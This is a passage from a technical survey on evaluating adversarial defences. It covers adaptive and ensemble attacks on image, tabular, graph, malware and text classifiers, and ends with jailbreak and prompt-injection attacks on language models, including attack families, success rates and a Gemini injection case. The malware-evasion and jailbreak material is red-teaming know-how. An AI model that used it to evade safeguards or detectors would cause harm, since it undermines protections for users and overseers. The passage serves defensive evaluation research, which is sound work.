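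An attacker can avoid the problem by computing adversarial examples on the bare network. If an altered image fools the bare network, the first prediction is wrong, and the layer's shift strengthens the wrong answer. The layer should therefore add little robustness to the network. The stable neural ODE in section 4 failed in a similar way. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count nine defences that adapt at test time and that Croce, Gowal and colleagues broke in 2022.

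Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image in many small steps. The added noise should mask the attacker's perturbation, and the denoising should give the classifier a clean image.

To attack the whole process, an evaluator must compute gradients through every denoising step and average them over many draws of the noise. A run with 100 denoising steps, 20 draws and 100 attack iterations takes 200,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model for each image. Using a rough approximation of the gradient or fewer draws saves compute, but it weakens the attack and so gives the defence a higher robustness score. An evaluator can instead compute gradients through a shortened purification with fewer, larger steps, then test each altered image against the full defence.

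Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, has a robust accuracy of 71.29% under AutoAttack's variant for randomised models. That figure is probably too high. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* notes that attacks adapted to the defence have lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification.

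### A defence with high AutoAttack scores

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, seemed unusually convincing. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. When they optimised an image towards a class such as "cat", cat-like features appeared, which many researchers regard as a sign of real robustness and useful gradients.

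The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise and other random changes, and feeds the stack to one network. Separate classifiers read several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their logits. CrossMax first shifts each layer's logits so that its top class scores 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. It then takes the third-highest score across the layers as the output for each class. A small change to the image can alter which layer supplies that score, so the gradient can change abruptly.

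Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its inventors' public code. They built up an attack in stages, with these results on 100 test images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| and gradients from a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
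| and averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| and more steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a similar attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple mean produced the largest single reduction on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the modified copy and tested them on the real defence, so every success was valid. They repeated each test ten times, and the standard deviations were at most four points, far less than the gap of about 51 points between the AutoAttack result and the final result on CIFAR-10. They did not test the larger models behind the 72% figure or the versions with adversarial training, because the inventors did not release them.

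Plain PGD beat AutoAttack here, probably because it ran for longer and so was less affected by the noise. The APGD-based version of the attack kept improving as the number of draws per gradient rose to about 100, whereas AutoAttack's variant for randomised models uses 20.

Habibi and colleagues used that 20-draw variant as the main test of a defence they published in 2026. The defence passes image features through simulated oscillators that start in random states and influence their neighbours. Without adversarial training, it has 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than that of the best deterministic model on RobustBench. Habibi and colleagues also ran Square Attack, PGD with up to 100 steps and five draws per gradient, and a transfer attack from an ordinary ResNet-50.

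Transfer attacks from such a different network are often weak, and five draws are few for a randomised model. The robustness also falls sharply when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two. The result may still be correct, but an attack designed around the oscillators, with many more draws, would test it much better.

### Searching for an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, but Yao and colleagues tried to automate part of the work. They noticed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same few components, and wrote a program called Adaptive AutoAttack, or A3, that searches for a good combination for each new defence. Liu, Cheng and colleagues used the same name for their method from section 5, which reuses successful starting directions but always runs the same basic attack.

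The program by Yao and colleagues chooses three things:

- **The attack algorithm and its settings.** The eight algorithms include PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack and NES, which estimates gradients from random samples. The settings include the number of steps, restarts and averaging over randomness.
- **The loss.** Options include cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss, DLR and the logit-matching loss from the attack on the detector, in targeted or untargeted form.
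- **Changes to the network.** The program can delete any layer whose input and output have the same dimensions, or use BPDA with one of three stand-ins.

The program changes the network f to t(f) and runs the attack s on the changed network, which turns the image x into x′ = s(x, t(f)). It then tests x′ on the original f, so a bad change to the network can waste compute but can't make a failed attack count as a success.

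The program first tries BPDA at every possible place in the network, then tries deleting each removable layer. It tests each change with cross-entropy APGD. Next it builds a sequence of attacks, three by default. Like AutoAE, it does this greedily, choosing each new attack for the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

To choose each attack, the program tries 64 candidates on 100 images, using the results so far to decide which settings to try next. It keeps the best 16 and tests them on 200 images, then keeps the best four and tests them on 400. This takes 11,200 attacks on single images, whereas running all 64 candidates on 10,000 images would take 640,000.

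Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defended models and compared it with AutoAttack, to which they had added BPDA. On ten models, it found adversarial examples for between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the test images. Some examples show where the gains came from:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search, default settings | Search, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 26.87% |
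| Xiao and colleagues, with adversarial training, budget 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 17.70% |
| JPEG compression and "reverse sigmoid" | 15.27% | 5.24% | |
| Random rotation | 22.29% | 13.45% | |
| Carmon and colleagues, adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% | |

The two largest gains needed extra compute. For the detector, the longer run used eight attacks instead of three. For the defence by Xiao and colleagues, the search allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, and the resulting attack took 38 hours, compared with less than three hours for AutoAttack. With default settings, the gain exceeded three points on nine models and was at most 38.1 points.

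The JPEG example illustrates layer deletion. The underlying network had 5.15% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding JPEG compression and a function that distorts the output scores raised the measured figure to 15.27%. When the search deleted the distorting function, measured accuracy fell to 5.24%, so the two additions had made the network harder to attack with AutoAttack but barely more robust.

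On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the search changed measured robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points. Yao and colleagues report that the attacks it found for these models ran 1.5 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, not counting the search time. For the network by Carmon and colleagues, AutoAttack took 638 minutes, while the search took 575 minutes and the resulting attack took another 282.

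The search partly matched human experts. Experts had used NES against a defence by Xiao and colleagues. Without NES, the search still reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the handmade attack. On a detector by Hu and colleagues, it reached 3.07%, compared with 0% for a handmade attack, using a relatively weak version of PGD that avoids overconfident predictions. On the detector by Stutz and colleagues, the longer run did better than their own best attack, which had left robust accuracy at 31.6%.

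The program can only combine components that someone has supplied, so a person has to invent any new kind of loss or stand-in that a defence needs.

### AI agents that write attacks

Language models can write new code rather than only combine components from a list. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the researchers who concluded in 2020 that automation was impossible, later helped build AutoAdvExBench, which tests whether AI agents can break defences without help.

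The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified defences from a course on attacking models. An agent gets a defence's source code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to produce altered images. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. Meeting this threshold is easier than matching the best attack a human expert could find.

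Their agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in the first version of the benchmark, the number of research defences that passed each stage was:

| Stage | Defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Mislead it with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Break it with a multi-step attack | 11 |

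On 29 of the 51 defences, the agent failed before it could try any attack. Old software was a major obstacle, and none of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When a defence had usable but misleading gradients, the agent never found a way around them, which is the step that requires an adaptive attack. Access to a published attack on the same defence didn't help much.

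Results improved within months. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the course defences. An ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87% respectively, which suggests that different agents fail on different defences, much as different attacks fail on different images.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested agents on a related task. It gave them pseudocode for four tests of medical prediction models, including two attacks that alter inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 runs correctly, while GPT-4o completed 11. This is evidence that agents can reliably implement attacks from pseudocode, but the agents did not have to design any attacks themselves.

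In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms that beat existing ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers. *Claudini* argues that attacks developed by agents should become the minimum standard for testing defences.

The 37% figure is probably a lower limit on what agents can do now. It comes from models well over a year old, and many of the failures in the first version were the kind of programming problems that newer models handle better. But a higher score on the same 51 defences would be harder to interpret, because published attacks on some of them may be in the training data. Testing on defences newer than the model would be fairer.

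### Combining the tests

A sound evaluation starts with a fixed ensemble, because a low score from AutoAttack settles the matter without further work. If the score is high, the evaluator looks for signs that the attacks failed for some reason other than robustness. The 2019 guidelines list several, and the defences in this section provide more:

- The loss jumps up and down during the attack instead of rising steadily, as Tramèr and colleagues saw with the defence by Xiao and colleagues.
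- Attacks that minimise l2 distance do almost as well under an l-infinity budget as attacks designed for it. On a sound evaluation they should do much worse.
- The model sometimes misclassifies the same unaltered image when it runs again. A generative classifier among the 13 defences did this 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply resubmit an image until it failed.
- A plot of the loss around an image has many sharp spikes. Zhang and colleagues found such spikes in the defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, and most of them disappeared when they fixed the random choices.

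An evaluator can also test the attack on a model with known adversarial examples. In a method by Zimmermann and colleagues, the evaluator retrains the final layer of the defended network so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should then succeed on every image. The attack from the original evaluation of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence succeeded on only 60%. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the original final layer may be harder to attack than the retrained one.

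The evaluator then designs an adaptive attack even if no warning signs appeared, as none clearly did when the inventors of the detector by Roth and colleagues evaluated it. The evaluator usually identifies the component that stops standard attacks, removes it or replaces it with a differentiable stand-in, writes a loss that reflects everything the attack has to fool, and checks the resulting images on the full defence. A search program or an AI agent can do some of this work, and ideally someone other than the defence's inventors does the rest.

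Adaptive attacks also need checking. The first version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues ran in several stages and measured the budget in each stage from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The perturbations could therefore grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the reported results wrong. Fort discovered the bug, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images to disk and using a separate script to check the size of the perturbations and run the original defence on the images. Once the images pass, the evaluator can add the attack to the ensemble.

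## Ensembles for tables, graphs, malware and text classifiers

Attack ensembles can work on tables, graphs, malware and text, but each kind of data needs its own definition of a permitted change and its own way to check a success. With images, a script that measures the size of the perturbation is enough for that check. Pixels can take almost any value, small changes are hard to see and do not change the correct label, and an attack can bring an image back within the budget by clipping or rescaling the perturbation. Little of this is true of a row in a bank's database, a citation network, a computer program or a sentence.

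| Data | What the attacker changes | What limits the change | How to check a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Pixel values | A distance | Measure the distance |
| Tables | Values in a row | A distance, and rules that link the columns | Evaluate the rules |
| Graphs | Edges between nodes | The number of edges changed | Count the edges |
| Malware | Parts of a program | The program has to keep working | Run the program |
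| Text | Characters, words or sentences | The meaning has to stay the same | Ask people |

### Tables

A row in a table describes something real, so its values have to fit together. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule. Some features cannot change at all, such as the parts of a loan record that the lender controls. Others have a minimum and a maximum. Each feature has a type, which may be a continuous number, a whole number or a category. Finally, some features depend on others: the hostname in a web address cannot be longer than the whole address. With Ω for the set of rules, the permitted perturbations of a row x are

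$$\Delta(x)=\{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ x+\delta\ \text{satisfies}\ \Omega\}$$

Ordinary PGD ignores Ω and tends to produce impossible rows. Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule:

$$L'(x)=L(x,y)-\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\mathrm{penalty}(x,\omega)$$

The penalty is zero if the row satisfies the rule and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For example, if a hostname has 30 characters but the whole address has only 25, the penalty could be 5.

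CAPGD takes its momentum and its rule for halving the step from APGD, so its user sets only the number of iterations. After each step, it repairs any feature that must equal a formula. For example, if a total must equal the sum of two parts, and a step moves the parts to 45 and 62 but the total to 103, the repair sets the total to 107. Because the repair comes after the projection, it can move the row outside the budget. The final check therefore tests the rules, the distance and the predicted label together.

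The other attack, MOEVA, is an evolutionary search that recombines and mutates a population of altered rows for 100 generations. Selection favours rows that the model gives a low probability for the correct class, that differ little from the original and that break few rules. MOEVA needs only the model's output probabilities. Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed.

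Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five types of neural network and four datasets, at an l2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses. Some of their results were:

| Dataset and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds for CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, VIME | 92.5% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 49.5% | 2, 70, 51 |
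| Phishing addresses, TabNet | 93.4% | 19.3% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 8, 165, 58 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1, 50, 10 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5, 77, 25 |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4, 107, 116 |

On all 15 networks outside the botnet dataset, CAA left lower robust accuracy than either component attack. The margin over the stronger component ranged from 0.2 to 6.8 points and averaged 2.2. CAPGD was the stronger component on ten networks and MOEVA on five. CAA was also faster than MOEVA on all 15, by up to five times, because CAPGD's quick gradient attack left fewer rows for MOEVA's slow search.

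Simonetto and colleagues chose the pair by comparing which rows each attack broke. CAPGD broke 477 rows that neither MOEVA nor a third attack, BF*, did, and MOEVA broke 953 that the other two missed. BF* added only five rows and took up to 418 times as long as CAA, so they left it out. An earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), also included CPGD, an older gradient attack. CAPGD broke all 132 rows that CPGD broke, so the 2024 version dropped CPGD.

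The botnet dataset has 360 rules, and CAPGD failed on every row. CAA found no more adversarial examples there than MOEVA alone and took 8% to 16% longer. MOEVA's results on this dataset depend heavily on how long it runs. One network's robust accuracy was 94.0% after 100 generations but zero after 1,000. Although CAPGD is parameter-free, users still have to choose MOEVA's population size, mutation rate and number of generations.

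Pairing the attacks matters more on some newer models. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two large pretrained networks that read labelled rows as part of their input and need no training on the dataset. On phishing addresses, one of them, TabICL, had 82.9% robust accuracy under CAPGD, the highest of seven neural networks. Under CAA it had 20.2% and ranked fourth, so an evaluator who ran only the gradient attack would have wrongly judged it the most robust. MOEVA also let Djilani and colleagues test random forests and boosted trees, which have no gradients.

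These robust accuracies cover only one class, so a model that labels every address as phishing would score 100%. After adversarial training, TabNet correctly classified 98.4% of the patients who died in intensive care, nearly 19 points more than before. This increase may mean only that it predicts death more often.

The rules also guarantee only that a changed row is possible, not that its original label is still correct. A patient with slightly different vital signs might really have survived, in which case the model's new answer would be correct. Measures have been proposed for whether a change to a table is unnoticeable, but Simonetto and colleagues note that no one had tested them on people.

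### Graphs

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network using their features and their connections. In a citation network, for example, it might predict a paper's topic from its words and from the papers it cites. The usual attacker adds or removes edges. If the matrix A has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and Ã is the altered version, a budget of Δ edges means

$$\|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta$$

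The factor of 2 is there because each edge appears twice in the matrix.

An edge is either present or absent, so an attack cannot change it by a small amount. The graph version of PGD therefore gives each possible change a probability between 0 and 1. It follows the gradient of the loss with respect to these probabilities, samples several graphs from them and keeps the one within the budget that gives the strongest attack. A greedy attack instead tries each change on its own, keeps the best and repeats.

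The rule for combining results also has to change when an attack targets the whole graph. Suppose that, out of ten nodes, attack A breaks nodes 1 to 5 and attack B breaks nodes 4 to 7. Counting every node that either attack breaks, as is done for images, would give 30% robust accuracy. But A and B produce different graphs, and there may be no permitted graph on which all seven nodes fail, so the combined result is the lower of the two accuracies, 50%. The image rule applies only when each attack targets one node at a time, because the attacker can then use a different graph for each node.

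In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) took the strongest attack at each budget and called the resulting curve an envelope. They sorted 49 published defences by type and picked seven before running any experiments. They tested both evasion, which changes the graph after training, and poisoning, which changes it before.

In one study of graph defences, even the baseline for attacks on the whole network was an ensemble. The study ran several attacks on an undefended network, chose the strongest at each budget and tested the altered graph on the defence. Attacks adapted to each defence lowered robustness, measured by the area under the curve, by a further 40% on average across all settings. Almost half of the defences were less robust than the undefended network.

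Combining attacks probably contributed much less than adapting them. PGD dominated the evasion attacks on whole networks, and other attacks rarely beat the greedy search on single nodes. Adding attacks designed for other defences usually changed the envelope only slightly. The evidence that a combination beats its best single attack is therefore weaker for graphs than for tables.

SVD-GCN, one of the seven defences, shows why adapting the attacks mattered. It replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns. Standard attacks use up their allowed changes on edges that this step filters out, and gradients through the step are unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues weighted each possible edge by how well it fits the patterns that the defence keeps. Their attacks reduced accuracy on one citation network to below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. The first working version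 took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for an attack on another defence.

They also published their altered graphs as a test set. Someone with a new defence can run it on these graphs without writing an attack, and if any graph removes the defence's advantage, the defence isn't robust. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs designed to attack it. SVD-GCN is especially vulnerable to new links to well-connected nodes, whereas three of the other defences are especially vulnerable to deleted links. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the strongest attack on a model was the one designed for that model.

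Limiting the number of changed edges does not guarantee that a node keeps its true label. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed up to twice as many edge changes as the node has neighbours, which is enough to remove every link and add as many new ones. In a citation graph, a paper with entirely different citations may belong to a different topic. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that real attackers may not be able to change arbitrary edges.

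Researchers can also overestimate how strong an attack is. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a test procedure to prevent this, partly because the way researchers divide a graph into training and test nodes can change which model ranks first.

### Malware

An attack on a malware detector can make large changes to a program, since users don't inspect its bytes, but the program has to keep its harmful function. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of adversarial malware. Adding material is usually safer than removing it. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) describes attacks that append bytes to the end of a file or put harmless content into unused regions, and warns that removing features may stop the program from running.

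*Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) attacks Android malware detectors that describe each app with 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera. An attacker can change a "no" to a "yes" by adding a request, and can change some "yes" answers to "no" by encrypting a function's name. Other features cannot change independently. For example, the permissions an app actually uses depend on the permissions it requests and the functions it calls.

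The "max" attack runs four versions of PGD that differ in how they turn the gradient into a step, and keeps the result with the highest loss for each app. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, an app evades detection exactly when its loss exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). Keeping the highest loss therefore gives the same result as counting the attack on an app as successful if any of the four versions succeeds.

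On 800 malicious apps, one adversarially trained detector had these accuracies:

| Attack | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, l2 version | 96.00% |
| PGD with the Adam optimiser | 93.50% |
| PGD, l-infinity version | 48.75% |
| PGD, l1 version | 41.50% |
| Strongest of the four for each app | 30.13% |

The combination broke 91 more apps than the best single attack. Across six detectors and two datasets, it beat the best single attack in nine of twelve cases and tied in the other three.

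However, all four attacks are variants of PGD and follow gradients, so they can fail together. On the second dataset, they left a detector trained in the same way with 37.25% accuracy, while an attack called mimicry, which uses no gradients, left it with 2.75%. Mimicry alters each malicious app to resemble each of 30 harmless ones in turn and looks for a version that evades detection.

Li and Li also repeated the "max" attack up to five times, each time starting from the previous result. This reduced one detector's accuracy from 45.00% to 15.00%. The repeated version is a chain rather than a pure ensemble, and it puts no distance limit on the total change.

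It is much less certain that the altered apps still work. Li and Li tested ten apps altered by a repeated attack on a phone emulator. Two could not run even before the attack. Of the other eight, three ran after it, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. Eight apps are too few to estimate a rate, and a simpler attack might damage fewer of them. But figures such as 30.13% come from changing features without checking that the resulting apps work, so they may not be true upper bounds.

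Later work suggests that adding more kinds of edit has limited value. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that can use 12 kinds of edit. With everything enabled, 67.74% of programs evaded the detector. Another configuration did equally well, and four kinds of edit accounted for most of the changes.

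### Text classifiers

Attacks on text can misspell words, replace them, rewrite whole sentences or add irrelevant ones. Readers can see all of these changes, so the usual requirement is that the meaning stays the same, but no formula reliably measures whether it does.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 methods to five language tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The methods included automatic attacks on words and sentences as well as examples written by people. Wang and colleagues then filtered the output of the automatic attacks in two stages:

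1. An example had to fool all three models used to create the benchmark. Attacks on words could change at most 15% of the words, and for attacks on sentences, only the examples most similar to the original stayed in.
2. Five people labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original.

The filters removed most of the apparent successes. The figures below are shares of the examples that the models had classified correctly before the attack:

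| Attack | Kind of edit | Film reviews, before and after filtering | Sentence pairs, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typing errors | 88.08%, 8.85% | 69.35%, 8.94% |
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 95.38%, 8.97% | 61.50%, 1.55% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Words that fit the context | 39.77%, 4.04% | 65.02%, 2.58% |
| T3 | Changes based on sentence structure | 97.69%, 10.45% | 91.23%, 3.41% |

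On sentence pairs, T3 had the highest success rate before filtering, but TextBugger produced more than twice as many usable examples.

Wang and colleagues' breakdown does not support their claim that about 90% of the automatic examples changed the meaning or misled people. Between 60% and 80% of the examples failed the first stage, many because they did not fool all three models, which has nothing to do with meaning. People then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest. That is still a high rate, especially since the first stage had already removed the most heavily altered examples.

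The benchmark includes a similar number of examples from each attack and reports average accuracy, instead of counting only the worst result for each input. A model that fails on one altered version of a sentence therefore still gets credit for the versions it classifies correctly. The best model Wang and colleagues tested averaged 60.86%, compared with 92.67% on the original tasks, and its worst-case accuracy could be much lower.

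Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, combined attacks text by text. For a competition on fooling misinformation detectors, they modified BERT-ATTACK and ran a genetic algorithm on the texts where it failed. One test used 405 fact-checking examples and a classifier based on the language model BERT. The standard versions of the two attacks fooled the classifier on 77% and 79% of the examples, and the combination fooled it on 97%.

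Some of this gain came from stronger components. The modified BERT-ATTACK ranked words differently and could replace more of them, and the genetic algorithm had twice its usual population. A newer single attack, CLARE, reached 100% on the same test.

These success rates include many texts whose meaning had changed. Automatic similarity scores for the altered texts ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, where 1 means the same meaning, but people judged that only 11% kept their meaning. In one case, a claim that *Grease* had no soundtrack became a claim that it had one, so a fact-checking model should change its answer. Lewoniewski and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to the automatic score being an average over sentences, which one reversed sentence in a long text barely lowers.

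More recent comparisons have a similar problem. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that an evolutionary attack reduced accuracy further than two other word-based attacks. But that attack changed nearly twice as many words and kept slightly less of the meaning, so some of its advantage may come from larger edits rather than a better search.

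### Choosing the attacks and checking their output

An evaluator who can run only a few attacks should choose ones that differ in the edits they make, the information they use and how they search. CAPGD and MOEVA can make the same edits to a row, but they use different information and search differently. For text, one might pair an attack that adds typing errors with one that rewrites sentences, since a spelling checker could stop only the typing errors.

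The validity check should be separate from the attacks. If an attack uses a similarity score to choose its edits, a high score is weak evidence that the edited text kept its meaning, because the attack may have found edits that change the meaning but still score highly.

The ensemble should also run the check before it stops attacking an input. CAA removes a row from the queue only after confirming that it satisfies the rules. Lewoniewski and colleagues' sequence moved on as soon as the classifier's prediction changed, so if the first attack had reversed a text's meaning, the genetic algorithm never searched for a valid alternative.

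Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on all 100 texts, but only 20% of each attack's results are valid, independently of the other's. An ensemble that stops at the first apparent success on each text finds 20 valid examples. If it checks the first attack's results for validity and then runs the second attack on the 80 texts without a valid example, it finds 36 valid examples, but this takes 80 more attack runs and 80 more checks. If people do the checking and this would delay the attacks, the evaluator can run both attacks on every text and have people check all the results afterwards.

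## Designing varied attacks on language models

Large language models write open-ended answers instead of picking one label from a short list as text classifiers do, and those with access to tools can also send email or edit files. Attackers misuse these models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its rules, for example by getting it to give dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model follows them instead of the user's request. Evaluators have many attacks of both kinds, but no combination has become a standard test as AutoAttack has for image classifiers.

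### Why there is no AutoAttack for language models

AutoAttack needs an agreed perturbation budget, and attacks on language models have none. A jailbreak does not have to resemble any original message, because a user can type anything. Evaluators limit other things, such as the number of queries or which text the attacker controls, and results under different limits are hard to compare. Checking whether a jailbreak succeeded is also harder than checking for a wrong label, because a judge, either a person or another model, has to decide whether the answer actually fulfills the harmful request.

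Gradients also help less against language models than against image models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image attack can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a text attack can only swap one token for another, and *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. PGD copes with the huge number of possible images because its gradient usually points towards better ones nearby. For text, the gradient points towards a mixture of tokens that nobody can type, and the nearest real token may have quite a different effect. This is a bigger problem than the size of the search space. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, while the number of images within the usual CIFAR-10 budget can have nearly 3,800 digits.

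Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens. By comparison, AutoAttack uses about 9,700 queries on an image that withstands all of its attacks.

An attack that doesn't use gradients needs another way to tell which failed attempts came close to succeeding. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for an attack meant to make Google's Gemini send private data to a stranger. Gemini either sends the data or doesn't, so most attempts score zero. Asking another model to rate the attempts did not help. The researchers instead counted the edits needed to turn Gemini's output into the command the attacker wants, so an output with the right command but without the private data scores better than an unrelated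 one.

Finally, people still find attacks on language models that programs miss, so a test without human attackers may miss a model's worst failures. Image models can be tested without people because simple programs such as PGD attack them far better than people do.

### Ways in which attacks can differ

Varying the loss and the search method was enough to make AutoAttack useful. Attacks on language models can differ in more ways, and a defence may fail against only one type of attack.

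| Dimension | Options | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights, output probabilities or text only | The defence works only while its details are secret |
| Search method | Gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary or tree search, people | An earlier search got stuck |
| Conversation | One message or many turns | Safety training covered mainly short exchanges |
| Language and encoding | Common or rare languages, ciphers, unusual spelling | The model understands forms of text that its safety training left out |
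| Framing | Direct requests, persuasion, fiction, harmless-looking tasks | The model judges a request by its stated purpose |
| Entry point | The user's message or third-party text | The model confuses data with instructions |

Early comparisons mostly ran a fixed list of attacks. *HarmBench* (2024) tested 18 methods on 33 language models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench also provided a clear threat model, a classification of harmful requests and a trained judge. Researchers still use its requests, often with newer attacks.

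Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, used them to run 13 jailbreak attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. They sort attacks into seven families by mechanism, such as rewriting by another language model, conversations over several turns, and small changes to the order or spelling of the text. Their results for four of the models illustrate why an average over attacks is a poor summary:

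| Model | Average success rate of the 13 attacks | Strongest attack | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8% | ReNeLLM | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | ReNeLLM | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | GPTFuzzer | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | ActorBreaker | 73.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the second-lowest average but does worst against its strongest attack, ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a harmless-looking task. The last column is closer to the real risk. Counting a request as broken if any of the 13 attacks succeeds on it would give a figure at least as high, but Xu and colleagues don't report that figure.

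An attack's record on old models is also a poor guide to its value on new ones. The LLM-Adaptive attack succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests to the six models outside the table. On the four models in the table, it succeeded on 5% of requests to Claude and none to the other three. An evaluator who relied only on this attack because of its record would have concluded that the four models were almost immune.

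Tests of a defence called Hidden State Guard show why it is useful to vary the number of turns and the language in a set of attacks. The defence examines a model's internal activity and blocks suspicious prompts before the model answers. On the model Mistral 7B, it cut the success rates of 11 attacks by at least 96%. But it cut the success rate of ActorBreaker, which works over several turns, by only 32%, and that of MultiJail, which uses other languages, by only 20%. ActorBreaker would still succeed on about half of the requests. The 11 attacks vary widely in framing, encoding and search method, so a suite of only those attacks would have looked diverse but missed both weaknesses.

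The attacks also differ in how many tokens they use, so it is worthwhile to run each one only on the inputs that earlier attacks failed on, as AutoAttack does. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that presents requests as programming tasks used about 900 tokens per request and succeeded on 57.5%. LLM-Adaptive used 444,000 tokens and succeeded on 97%. Running the programming attack first would leave 42.5% of requests for LLM-Adaptive and reduce total token use by about 57%, if the remaining requests need no more tokens than average.

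Papers that propose defences still commonly test them on fixed suites of attacks. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report that their defence stopped an average of 97.00% of attacks on one model and 98.43% on another, across seven kinds of jailbreak. With averages this high, none of the seven is likely to have succeeded often, but the suite may lack an attack that would break the defence. Dang and colleagues also mention a newer attack, Chimera, that combines several jailbreak techniques in one prompt. Like a chained attack on an image, it may succeed where each technique fails alone, so a suite that only includes the techniques separately does not cover it.

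### Twelve defences and four families of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods from four families. All four repeat the same cycle of proposing attacks, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the search.

- **Gradients.** The researchers used GCG, but on only one defence, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
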